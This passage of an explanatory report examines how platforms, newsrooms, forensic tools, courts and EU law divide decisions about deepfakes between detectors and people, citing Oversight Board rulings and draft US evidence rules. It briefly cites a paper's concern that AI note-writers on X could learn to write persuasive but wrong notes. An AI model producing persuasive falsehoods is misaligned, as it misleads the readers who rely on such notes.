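On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings. Text on the video presented the scene as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views.

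Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software didn't give it enough priority to reach a reviewer. On the day it was posted, a separate classifier put the video in a queue for outside fact-checkers. The fact-checkers never opened it, which the Oversight Board describes as not unusual, since Meta flags more suspected misinformation than they can check.

One of the users then appealed to the Board. Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board had selected the case, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied a High Risk AI label. The Board's questions about the people behind the page also led Meta to investigate and disable three administrators' accounts, which removed the page and the video.

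This system has software, outside fact-checkers, in-house specialists and an appeal, but the video stayed up unlabelled because each stage depended on an earlier one passing the video on. Although Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, its moderation software kept using the same models and thresholds.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes a similar case from November 2025. A Facebook user posted a realistic fake video of a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees and rape. The councillor and another user reported it, and both appealed when it stayed up. No human at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeals.

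When the Board raised the case, Meta did examine the video and concluded that it needed neither removal nor an AI label. Meta cited its low engagement and "satirical" nature, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*. The video and its album had drawn about 5,000 views. Low engagement might be a sensible reason to put a post low in a queue, but even a small audience can matter to a local politician, whose voters may be part of it.

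The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. A majority thought it would otherwise have deserved a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. They were all applying the same rules and nobody disputed that the video was fake, so more accurate detection would not have settled the disagreement.

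### When reviewers answer a different question

A Facebook video from January 2026 showed an AI-generated Buddhist monk on a peace march asking for support, and its caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026) reports that three users flagged the post as a scam, but automated and human reviewers found no violation each time and left it up.

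A majority of the Board agreed, mainly because the account described itself as an "AI narrator" and the subscription page called the project unofficial and fictional. But the Board also found that the video should have had an AI Info label. The users had complained about a scam, and a reviewer could correctly reject that complaint without addressing the missing label. If a platform wants its reviewers to decide whether an item is AI-made, it has to ask them that question separately.

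The plain High Risk label covers fakes that need no AI. Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) describes an eight-second clip that circulated after former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested. It shows protesters with a Serbian flag, but people chant Duterte's name on the soundtrack and a text overlay places the scene in the Netherlands. Ordinary dubbing could produce such a clip, and a detector of AI-generated images could be correct not to flag it. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed that the post could stay up but found that it should have carried the label. The post was also nearly identical to material that fact-checkers had already rated.

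These rulings can't be used to estimate how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses a handful of appeals that raise important questions. They are better evidence of where cases get stuck. The rulings are also slow. A user posted an apparently AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar in November 2025, and the Board was still considering it in May 2026, when the user deleted it and ended the case. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* notes that Magyar had by then gone from opposition leader to prime minister.

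### What the Board wants changed

After the Haifa case, the Board asked Meta to create clearer ways for its automated systems and ordinary reviewers to send content to the staff who can apply High Risk labels, so that those staff could apply them far more often. It also asked for quarterly figures on how many of these labels they apply, and for stronger video and audio detectors.

Meta replied on 8 May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes that Meta declined to create a separate rulebook for AI-generated content. Meta reported partly adopting the recommendations on detection and provenance, and was still "assessing feasibility" for more frequent High Risk labels. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under such assessment for more than two years.

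By September, the Oversight Board was calling Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

Sending many more cases to the same specialists would not be enough, since they would soon have a backlog of their own. Meta could let ordinary reviewers apply a High Risk label when a fact-checker has already debunked a nearly identical video. That would have covered the Haifa video, because the news agency AFP had identified a very similar one as AI-generated. Meta automatically applies fact-checkers' ratings to copies only if they are identical or almost identical, and the Board suspects that the added text prevented a match.

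### YouTube asks the person in the picture

YouTube's likeness detection gives part of the decision to somebody who often knows the answer: the person whose face appears in the video.

On YouTube, a person enrols with a government ID and a short video of their face. Software then scans each new upload once for matching faces and lists possible matches, which the person can sort by number of views. They can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim, or archive the match and leave the video up. If they ask for removal, a YouTube operations team reviews the request and may see a frame from the enrolment video to help it identify the face.

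The software mainly finds a face and can't reliably establish that the face is fake. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine footage, such as a clip from the person's own channel that somebody else has uploaded. An operations reviewer may struggle to tell a good fake from an obscure real interview, but the person shown will usually know whether they gave the interview.

They also have an interest in the outcome. A politician might want to remove a convincing deepfake, an obvious parody and an embarrassing real recording, but the parody and the real recording may deserve to stay. This is a good reason for the company to make the final decision. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* states that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that the company takes parody and satire into account, even when the target is a world leader.

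If the enrolled person never opens the list, nothing happens to the videos on it. The design therefore produces few wrongful removals but offers little protection to people who haven't enrolled or don't have time to check. Fakes that the scan misses won't appear on the list, though anybody who finds one can still file an ordinary privacy complaint.

YouTube has made the tool much more widely available. In March, it extended access beyond the creators who had it first (Axios, 2026, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*). In September, it added voice matching to make face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). In December, it opened the tool to every signed-in user, with or without a channel (Gangwar, 2026, *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app*).

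There is no published error rate. The closest evidence comes from Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, who told Axios that most matches turn out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". Creators had asked for relatively few removals. The low number could mean that harmful deepfakes of them were rare, that the software mostly found real clips and harmless tributes, or that busy creators didn't check the matches. Celebrities, unlike schoolteachers, may also welcome some imitations as publicity.

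Uploaders also need a way to respond. When YouTube began taking complaints about AI likenesses in 2024, it gave uploaders 48 hours to act on a complaint, according to Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. Since August 2026, uploaders have been able to choose from four dispute categories when a likeness claim blocks their video, according to Rijo (2026), *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. A blocked video brings no strike against the channel, but the uploader can't keep the video online by sharing revenue with the person depicted, an arrangement common with copyright claims.

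### Deezer's automatic tags

Deezer, a French music streaming service, handles ordinary cases almost entirely by machine. In June 2025 it began showing listeners a tag on albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. A detector checks each new delivery for traces of popular generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer excludes the tracks it identifies from algorithmic recommendations and its own playlists, but listeners can still find them by searching.

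Much of this is due to volume. In November 2025 Deezer reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of all deliveries. Human reviewers might not have helped much anyway. In a survey Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell AI-generated tracks from human ones.

The detector grew out of work by Deezer's researchers. In *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin trained a classifier on real recordings and on copies passed through the kind of audio encoder AI generators use. It was right 99.8% of the time, but they spent much of the paper explaining why that isn't enough. Altering the audio could defeat the classifier, and it had trouble with encoders it hadn't trained on. They also asked how a musician could contest a wrong result.

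If Deezer's working detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of human-made tracks, it would tag about 190 of the roughly 97,000 delivered each day in November 2025. More than 99% of its tags would still be right, because AI tracks were so common. But the musicians who made those 190 tracks would lose recommendations, and therefore some income, because of a trace that neither they nor their listeners could hear. They could offer the separate recordings of each instrument or the project file from the editing program, which are better evidence than another listen. An appeal would be useful only if somebody at Deezer examined this evidence instead of running the same detector again.

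YouTube has also linked detection to payment. Diab (2026) announced on 4 December, in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, that YouTube detects simulated singing voices and excludes fully AI-generated tracks from its payouts from subscription revenue.

### Community Notes on X

On X, formerly Twitter, users judge the posts. Volunteers can propose a note that adds context to a post, for instance that a picture is AI-generated or comes from an older war. Other volunteers rate the note, and software uses the ratings to determine whether everyone sees it.

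A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every argument, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its published model predicts each rating as

*rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. The term *i*ₙ is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. X's basic rule is to show a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

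Suppose *μ* is 0.3, raters are of average generosity (*i*ᵤ = 0), and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5 would have a predicted rating of 1.0 from one camp and 0 from the other, and X would not show it. A note with *i*ₙ = 0.45 and *f*ₙ = 0.05 would have predicted ratings of 0.8 and 0.7, and X would show it.

This measures agreement, not accuracy. If a fake fools both camps, both could approve a note calling it authentic. A correct note about a fake that one camp badly wants to believe may never appear. A 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of 1.7 million notes, on all subjects, had never been published.

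Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. This reverses the arrangement in which a detector scores media and a person writes up the result. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper with co-authors from X, recommends this division but acknowledges that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, or learn to write persuasive but wrong notes.

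Contributors can attach a note to the picture itself, and software then shows the note on other posts with the same picture. Wrong notes spread this way as efficiently as right ones. A post's author can ask for further review, which brings in more raters.

### Published figures and shrinking teams

The platforms' statistics mostly combine authenticity decisions with all other moderation. TikTok reported removing about 211 million videos in the first quarter of 2025. Automation removed 184 million of them, or 87%, and TikTok later reinstated about 7.5 million, or 3.6% of all removals. Meta estimated in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

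TikTok's figure counts only reinstatements, so it is a minimum for wrongful removals, while Meta's is an estimate of all of them. The two therefore don't show that TikTok was more accurate. Neither figure can be applied to deepfakes, because software that easily recognises nudity may be very poor at recognising a cloned voice, and a missing AI label doesn't count as a removal. YouTube's appeal figures also combine every kind of rule. The Oversight Board requested a quarterly count of High Risk labels, which would be a modest start but would show only how often staff use them.

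The companies have been cutting the staff who handle such cases. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of UK moderation jobs at risk while moving more of the work to AI. Meta's cuts seem to have affected more than its ordinary reviewers. Many of the outside organisations that warn Meta about dangerous falsehoods told the Oversight Board that the company had become less responsive, partly because its internal teams had lost so much capacity. One reason Meta left the Haifa video alone was that it had received no such warning. In January 2025 Meta had also announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move towards user-written notes like those on X.

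### What a wrong verdict costs

The amount of human attention an item gets doesn't closely follow the seriousness of the consequence.

| System | Consequence for the item | Where a person enters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI Info | Information label | Usually nowhere, apart from the poster's disclosure |
| Meta's High Risk labels | Warning, and sometimes a pop-up before resharing | In-house staff, before the label appears |
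| Fact-checks on Meta, outside the US | Label, and often reduced reach | Outside fact-checkers, if they open the case |
| X's Community Notes | Note under the post | Volunteers, before the note appears |
| YouTube's likeness detection | Possible removal | The person depicted, then YouTube staff |
| Deezer's AI tags | Tag, lost recommendations and probably lost income | Not in the ordinary path |

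Meta lets only a small group of specialists apply its High Risk label, even though the label doesn't automatically reduce a post's reach, whereas Deezer's software removes tracks from recommendations automatically. This is partly because Meta's specialists have to judge whether a post could seriously mislead the public, while Deezer's detector checks only for traces of an AI generator. But if a wrong warning does much less harm than an unlabelled fake about a war, the threshold rule from decision theory implies that Meta should label far more posts.

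The photographers' complaints in 2024 are a reason for caution, because a false "AI" label can harm somebody who sells news pictures, or a witness who has filmed an atrocity, nearly as much as removal can. While an item waits for a reviewer, software could apply a provisional "not yet verified" label, which would be less harmful than an "AI" label. Some of Meta's systems outside the US already do something similar, reducing a suspicious post's reach until fact-checkers review it. If they never review it, Meta still has to decide when to end the reduction.

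Removal and lost income are harder to reverse, because the audience lost in the meantime doesn't come back. Missed fakes can do lasting harm too, even if few people see them. In June 2026 the Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* overturned Meta's decision to leave up a reportedly AI-generated Instagram video impersonating a woman who was not a public figure. The person depicted is likely to be the first to report such a video, so a platform could send every report from someone who says a video shows them doing something they never did straight to a human reviewer.

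## How do newsrooms, forensic services and courts divide the decision?

Newsrooms, forensic examiners and courts handle far fewer items than platforms do, and one mistake can ruin a reputation or put somebody in prison. A person usually makes the decision and treats a detector's result as one piece of evidence among several, though some people never use a detector.

### How a newsroom checks a video

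Suppose a news desk receives a clip of a burning oil depot, reportedly filmed that morning. A journalist starts by trying to find whoever posted it first and asking them for the original file. Someone who filmed the fire can often also supply footage from the minutes before and after the clip, and explain where they were standing.

The journalist then looks for earlier copies with a reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to a still from the clip. If the same flames appeared in a 2019 news report, the journalist can stop checking.

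The journalist then checks the location by comparing buildings, road signs and hills with satellite and street-level pictures (geolocation). Shadows give a rough time of day, and weather records may rule out the claimed date. Footage from a second witness is especially useful, as it was for the video of Netanyahu in the café.

The detector's result comes last in this example. Teams such as BBC Verify and AFP's fact-checkers make broadly the same checks, but the order varies. A journalist in a hurry may try the detector first because it takes seconds. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, by two staff members of the human rights group WITNESS, accepts detectors as a starting point alongside the other checks, but not as a substitute for them.

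According to the same article, which is based on tests from February 2024, most misleading footage online was real material with the wrong date, time or place, or had been edited with older software, though audio was the exception. AI fakes have become more common since then. Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times in total. Even a total of 20 million would average nearly 180,000 views per item.

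Somebody had already identified these fakes, so they can't show how many the fact-checkers missed. About three quarters of Full Fact's work still concerns other kinds of claim, and an AI detector would be little help with most of those.

### When the detector disagrees with the other evidence

Suppose the desk has spoken to the person who filmed the depot, matched the buildings and obtained a second witness's footage, and puts the chance of a fake at 1%. It then runs a still through FaceOnLive, which flags it. At the error rates Rettinger and colleagues measured, the flag multiplies the odds of a fake by 8.75 (70% divided by 8%), which raises the chance from 1% to about 8%. The desk then has good reason to check the footage again, but not to drop the story.

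A "real" verdict is even less informative. If the desk is 90% sure that a clip is fake, because the politician in it was abroad that day, a "real" verdict from the same tool lowers that confidence only to about 75%. Both calculations assume that the tool performs as well on the desk's material as it did in the test, which an editor usually can't know.

Detection results sometimes conflict because of the copy being tested. WITNESS staff tested a phone call that imitated President Biden with a cloned voice. A detector rated a downloaded version 74% likely to be fake, but rated a recording of the call played aloud "highly likely real". Using the wrong kind of tool can also cause a conflict. A detector built for AI-generated images classified a still from a face-swapped video of Putin as probably real. An editor who gets a surprising result should therefore look for a better copy and find out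 what the tool can detect.

If the conflict remains, the editor can consult a forensic specialist, publish the clip with the doubts explained, or leave it out. GIJN recommends telling readers which tools the journalists used, what limits those tools have and how to interpret their confidence figures. A newsroom has an advantage over a platform because it can wait before publishing, whereas a platform is usually already showing the clip while it decides.

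### Services that add analysts to detectors

Many newsrooms have no forensic specialist. TrueMedia.org, a US non-profit led by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, offered journalists and fact-checkers free automated verdicts during the 2024 elections, with analysts to check them.

TrueMedia.org's *FAQ* describes a set of detectors, most of them from partner companies, that looked for altered faces, fully generated images, odd visual noise, and cloned or manipulated sound. The software combined their results into a probability and a verdict such as "highly suspicious". At the launch, Etzioni put the accuracy at about 90% across images, video and audio, according to GeekWire.

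That figure combines both kinds of error. According to the *FAQ*, one cause of false alarms was that the detectors looked for discontinuities, so they could flag an ordinary TikTok video as suspicious because of its quick cuts.

A person can easily recognise quick cuts as editing. At TrueMedia.org, a team of analysts in the US reviewed queries, and their findings replaced the automated ones. But users could share links to the assessments, so a wrong automated verdict might have spread before an analyst corrected it.

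TrueMedia.org closed in January 2025, after the US election it had mainly prepared for, and released its software as open source. Anyone reviving the service would need their own analysts and probably new agreements with the companies that supplied most of the detectors.

WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force puts much more expert work into each case. It passes suspicious items from journalists and fact-checkers to outside forensic experts, who examine them with their own tools. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, has described three early cases, all involving leaked audio. The experts were almost certain that a recording from Sudan was authentic. They reached no conclusion about one from West Africa, because it had background noise and the only copy came from Twitter. The third was a clip that an Indian politician had dismissed as an AI fake. The experts used almost an hour of other recordings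 to model the politician's voice, and concluded that the clip was at least partly real.

An inconclusive answer frustrates an editor with a deadline, but it is better than a guess. A detector that had to label the West African recording "real" or "fake" would have hidden how little anyone could tell from it. The Indian case also shows why a newsroom might want experts even when nobody has made a deepfake, since people can dismiss any recording as AI-made. GIJN considers this deniability the biggest threat from AI-generated media.

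### Software that summarises for investigators

Police and prosecutors have another way to begin checking a file without a specialist. Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis* describes Magnet Verify, a program that examines the structure of a photo or video file. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators arrange data inside a file in characteristic ways. The program compares these patterns, checks for altered timestamps or locations, and reports more than 50 data points.

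Most investigators can't interpret these, so the program also writes a summary. One example begins, "There is strong support the submitted file is not camera original", and adds that there is support for the file having last been encoded by the video editor CapCut. An examiner can open the full data, trace the conclusion to the tests behind it and testify about them.

This summary is more careful than a bare "fake", but an investigator could still misread it. A real video is no longer camera original once a witness trims it in CapCut, while filming a deepfake off a screen with a phone produces a camera-original file.

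Magnet Forensics says examiners will always be essential, but it also tells customers that investigators and prosecutors can assess files confidently without deep technical expertise. The examiner's review may be optional in practice, because an investigator can read the summary, decide whom to question and never request a full examination. Most US criminal cases end in a plea bargain, so a summary could influence a prosecution without anyone explaining it under oath.

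The company emphasises that the same file always gives the same result. This helps when two sides need to check each other's work, but a defence lawyer would also want to know how often the summaries are wrong on files like the one in the case.

### Who decides in a US court

In a US federal jury trial, the judge and the jury share the decision. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who says "I filmed this" is often enough. The judge decides only whether the evidence reaches that minimum. If it does, the jury hears any objections and decides whether to believe the recording.

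This is a low barrier, and jurors are members of the public, who accepted about a third of the fakes in the experiment on evidence photographs. Either side can therefore call an expert. Under Rule 702, the expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

An expert who testifies about a deepfake detector's result should presumably be able to explain what material the detector was trained on, how often it errs on similar files, and whether compression or editing could have caused the result. Even then, the jury may not get a clear answer. Maura Grossman, a specialist in electronic evidence, told Thomson Reuters that automated detectors often fail and that human experts can give only probabilities.

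### Evidence from a machine without an expert

Rule 702 leaves a gap when a party offers an AI system's output through a witness who, in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules, proposed Rule 707, under which the output would have to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion. If a police officer ran a video through a detector and printed "96% AI-generated", for example, the prosecution couldn't avoid those standards by calling only the officer.

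The proposal drew more than 70 written comments during the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, some people thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others replied that courts were already seeing AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. People also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Opponents of requiring one argued that unbiased validation tests could show a system to be reliable, or that future AI might validate itself.

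The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge rely on other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. This seems a sensible compromise for detectors. A validation study can show how often a program is wrong on a set of test files, but someone still has to explain whether the disputed file resembles them.

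The committee recommended no action on the redraft, and in June the judiciary's Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, sent it back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer.

### When one side alleges a deepfake

A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with recordings that one side calls fake. Before its May 2026 session, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had discussed the problem at six meetings and prepared a text, but hadn't approved it. Under the draft, the side alleging a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is one. If it succeeds, the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than Rule 901 sets today, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

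| Situation | What the party offering the recording must show |
|---|---|
| Present Rule 901 | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic |
| Draft 901(c), with a bare allegation of a deepfake | The same |
| Draft 901(c), with enough evidence of a deepfake | That it is more likely than not authentic |

The first step stops a party from forcing a dispute over every inconvenient recording just by calling it AI. Whether a detector's flag should be enough to pass this step depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose one in ten challenged recordings is fake. A flag from a tool with FaceOnLive's error rates would raise the chance that a recording is fake from 10% to 49%, while a flag from the more accurate detector on the imaginary platform would raise it to 84%. A judge won't decide by arithmetic alone, but will find a detector's score hard to use without knowing its error rates.

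At the second step, the judge might see evidence that the jury does not. Judges are mostly not bound by the rules of evidence when they decide whether evidence is admissible, so a judge could probably consider a detector's result that would be inadmissible at trial. The draft of Rule 707 may not prevent this, because it covers evidence "presented at trial".

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Neither rule is in force, so judges still use the existing rules.

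### A fake witness in California

Judges can sometimes expose a fake without new rules or a detector. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed witnesses testifying.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious while looking at the exhibits. One seemed to show a real interaction with a woman named Geri Haas. Two others, supposedly of the same woman, had a looping picture and an expressionless face, according to EDRM, an electronic evidence organisation. The judge grew more suspicious at a hearing in June 2025, when the plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, mentioned that some people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't contact them.

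Kolakowski then ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits. Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. But its metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, and Apple's AI features require iOS 18 and a far newer phone, as the judge noted in the order quoted by eDiscovery Today (2025). Metadata is easy to alter, but a forger has little reason to add details that contradict their own explanation.

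Kolakowski dismissed the case in September and refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. None of these accounts mentions detection software. The judge relied on a comparison with a genuine clip, a party's answers and the file's metadata, much as a newsroom might.

The fake was also clumsy because its picture looped, and the next one may not have that flaw. A CU Boulder (2025) article about a University of Colorado report calling for court reforms mentions a Washington Post reporter's demonstration that Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, could easily make fake police body-camera footage.

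### Fakes that nobody tests

Judge Kolakowski caught the fake because she happened to look closely. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas where a fake got much further. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's indictment for something that never happened. The court later dismissed the case at the government's request, and the reason became public only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

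Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it. The people drafting the evidence rules learned of the case from a judge's survey response. An investigator with software like Magnet Verify might have noticed something wrong with the files, but would first have had to decide to check material from an informant the government trusted.

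Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so their decisions about deepfakes are hard to learn from. In New Hampshire, prosecutors charged Jaxen Cole, a social media personality, with two felony counts over an alleged deepfake of a police officer. It was the first case under a new state law, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. A jury found Cole not guilty in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). The verdict alone doesn't show whether the jurors doubted that the video was a deepfake or thought the prosecution had failed to prove something else.

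### What slowness gains and loses

With more time, people can look for evidence outside the file. A detector could have scored the Mendones videos in seconds, but a person would still have had to ask the plaintiff where the witnesses were. A court can also order people to answer, and the opposing side has a strong motive to find mistakes. In a newsroom, a few extra hours may be enough for a second witness to post footage or for the person who filmed the clip to return a call.

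Journalists can't check many items with these methods. If each check takes two hours and each journalist spends six hours a day on them, a desk of ten can check 30 items a day. The imaginary platform receives 10,000 fakes a day. Journalists have to choose what to check, and they will probably favour items that are already popular or concern famous people. If someone circulates a fake of their neighbour, journalists are unlikely to check it.

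Verdicts also tend to come late. A fact-check can still help after an item has spread if platforms attach it to later copies, but Meta never attached AFP's finding to the altered Haifa video. Courts take even longer. A grand jury indicted Cole in September 2025, and the acquittal came almost a year later.

The cost of proving authenticity is a particular problem in court. A large company can keep original files, access logs and signed provenance records, and pay an expert to explain them. A tenant with a video that a neighbour forwarded on WhatsApp may have none of these. Brinsa argues that when a file alone can't establish its authenticity, whoever holds its history wins. Draft Rule 901(c) could further disadvantage honest people with poor records, because they would have to prove more once the other side had produced some evidence of fakery. But leaving the current rule unchanged hurts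 people whose opponents submit good fakes.

Courts also have no equivalent of the random sample a platform can take of its unflagged uploads. They examine a recording's authenticity mainly when someone challenges it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes threaten US courts, but that there have been few cases so far. The small number of cases could mean that deepfakes are still rare in evidence, or that judges and lawyers are accepting them without noticing.

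## When does the law require a human decision?

In court, a judge or jury always makes the final decision. Platforms make far more decisions about authenticity, but few laws require a person to make them. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which mostly let a machine decide first and bring in a person if somebody complains.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on services that host users' content. It lets a platform remove a video because a detector classified it as fake, as long as the video is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Some of these decisions are expected to be made "exclusively by automated means", according to Recital 54, an explanatory passage that Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* prints beside the articles.

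Article 17, in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires a host to provide a "statement of reasons" whenever it removes or demotes content, stops payments for it, or suspends an account. The host must give the facts behind the decision, explain how to contest it, and disclose any use of automated means to find the content or decide what to do about it. A photographer would learn whether software was involved, but the article doesn't require the host to disclose the detector's score, its threshold or its record on similar pictures.

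Labels aren't on the list of restrictions, so if Meta's software wrongly adds "AI Info" to a genuine photograph and the picture loses no reach, Meta probably doesn't owe the photographer a statement of reasons or the complaint procedure that goes with it.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires human involvement when users complain about a platform's decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Supervision could mean that an employee reads every complaint, or that one employee oversees software that answers thousands. Recital 58, under which complaints should be "subject to human review where automated means are used", suggests the first reading. But recitals only help to interpret the articles, so a platform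 could still argue that less human review is enough.

The right to complain also covers missed fakes, so someone who reported a deepfake can contest the platform's decision to leave it up. If nobody reports the video, the DSA doesn't require anyone to review it. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. A user whose complaint fails can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform and can take up to 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, which is usually far too late for a news clip.

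A system like Disney's, in which administrator review is optional, would therefore be lawful under the DSA for the first verdict. A large platform that used it would still need staff to handle complaints.

Article 15 also requires annual reports on any automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but doesn't specify how to measure either. A platform might use the share of removals it reversed on appeal, but this would leave out every fake the software missed. Because the article ties the error rate to the precise purposes of the software, a platform should arguably report its deepfake detector's errors separately from those of its nudity filter.

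Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also reduce risks to society, such as harm to elections. Article 35 lists one possible measure as marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to point them out. It doesn't specify whether software or a person applies the marking.

A Dutch case shows how a court has applied the duty to give reasons. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and PhD student, criticised the European Commission in a post on X. X wrongly linked the post to child sexual exploitation and hid his account from search suggestions. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that Mekić heard about the restriction from other users and got the real explanation only in January 2024, when X had lifted the restriction or was about to. The court found X's first two replies too vague for Article 17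 and awarded Mekić the $1.87 in compensation he had asked for. The post had nothing to do with deepfakes, but someone could make the same argument if a detector flagged their genuine video.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

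An organisation might try to avoid this by having an employee sign off whatever the machine produces. The leading judgment on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

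The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. The third condition was met because banks drew "strongly" on the score, and a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision, even though a bank made the final one.

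The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 to explain its scoring, and the bank would have that duty without the information needed to fulfil it.

The Court's reasoning could also apply to a detector. Suppose a picture agency buys scores from a detector company and drops freelancers whose photographs score as fake. An editor signs each dismissal but has followed 199 of the last 200 flags. The detector's score could then count as the real decision, with the editor's signature only a formality.

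How far this holds depends on the facts. The SCHUFA result rests on the German court's finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice gave no percentage above which following a score becomes relying on it. A high rate of agreement can be consistent with careful review, since a careful editor would follow nearly all the flags they received if 98% of them were right. But if only 32% were right, as on the imaginary platform, about 135 of the 200 flags would be false, and an editor who followed nearly all 200 must have approved almost all of the false ones.

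An overall agreement rate can also hide the problem. The SCHUFA finding was about low scores, which are the ones that hurt people. An editor who follows every "fake" flag could still report disagreeing often by questioning many "authentic" verdicts.

A bigger difference is that SCHUFA scored a person, using data about that person, whereas a detector scores a file. A freelancer who photographs a flood may appear nowhere in the picture, and the detector company may not know who took it, so it is hard to see the company as having made a decision about the freelancer. The agency does know who took it, and its dismissal of the freelancer is plainly a decision about a person. I therefore think the analogy is stronger against the organisation that uses the score than against the company that supplies it.

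A platform that runs its own detector with its own reviewers is responsible either way, so it doesn't create the gap that troubled the Court. The issue is whether the reviewers do enough for the decision not to be "solely" automated.

### How serious the effect must be

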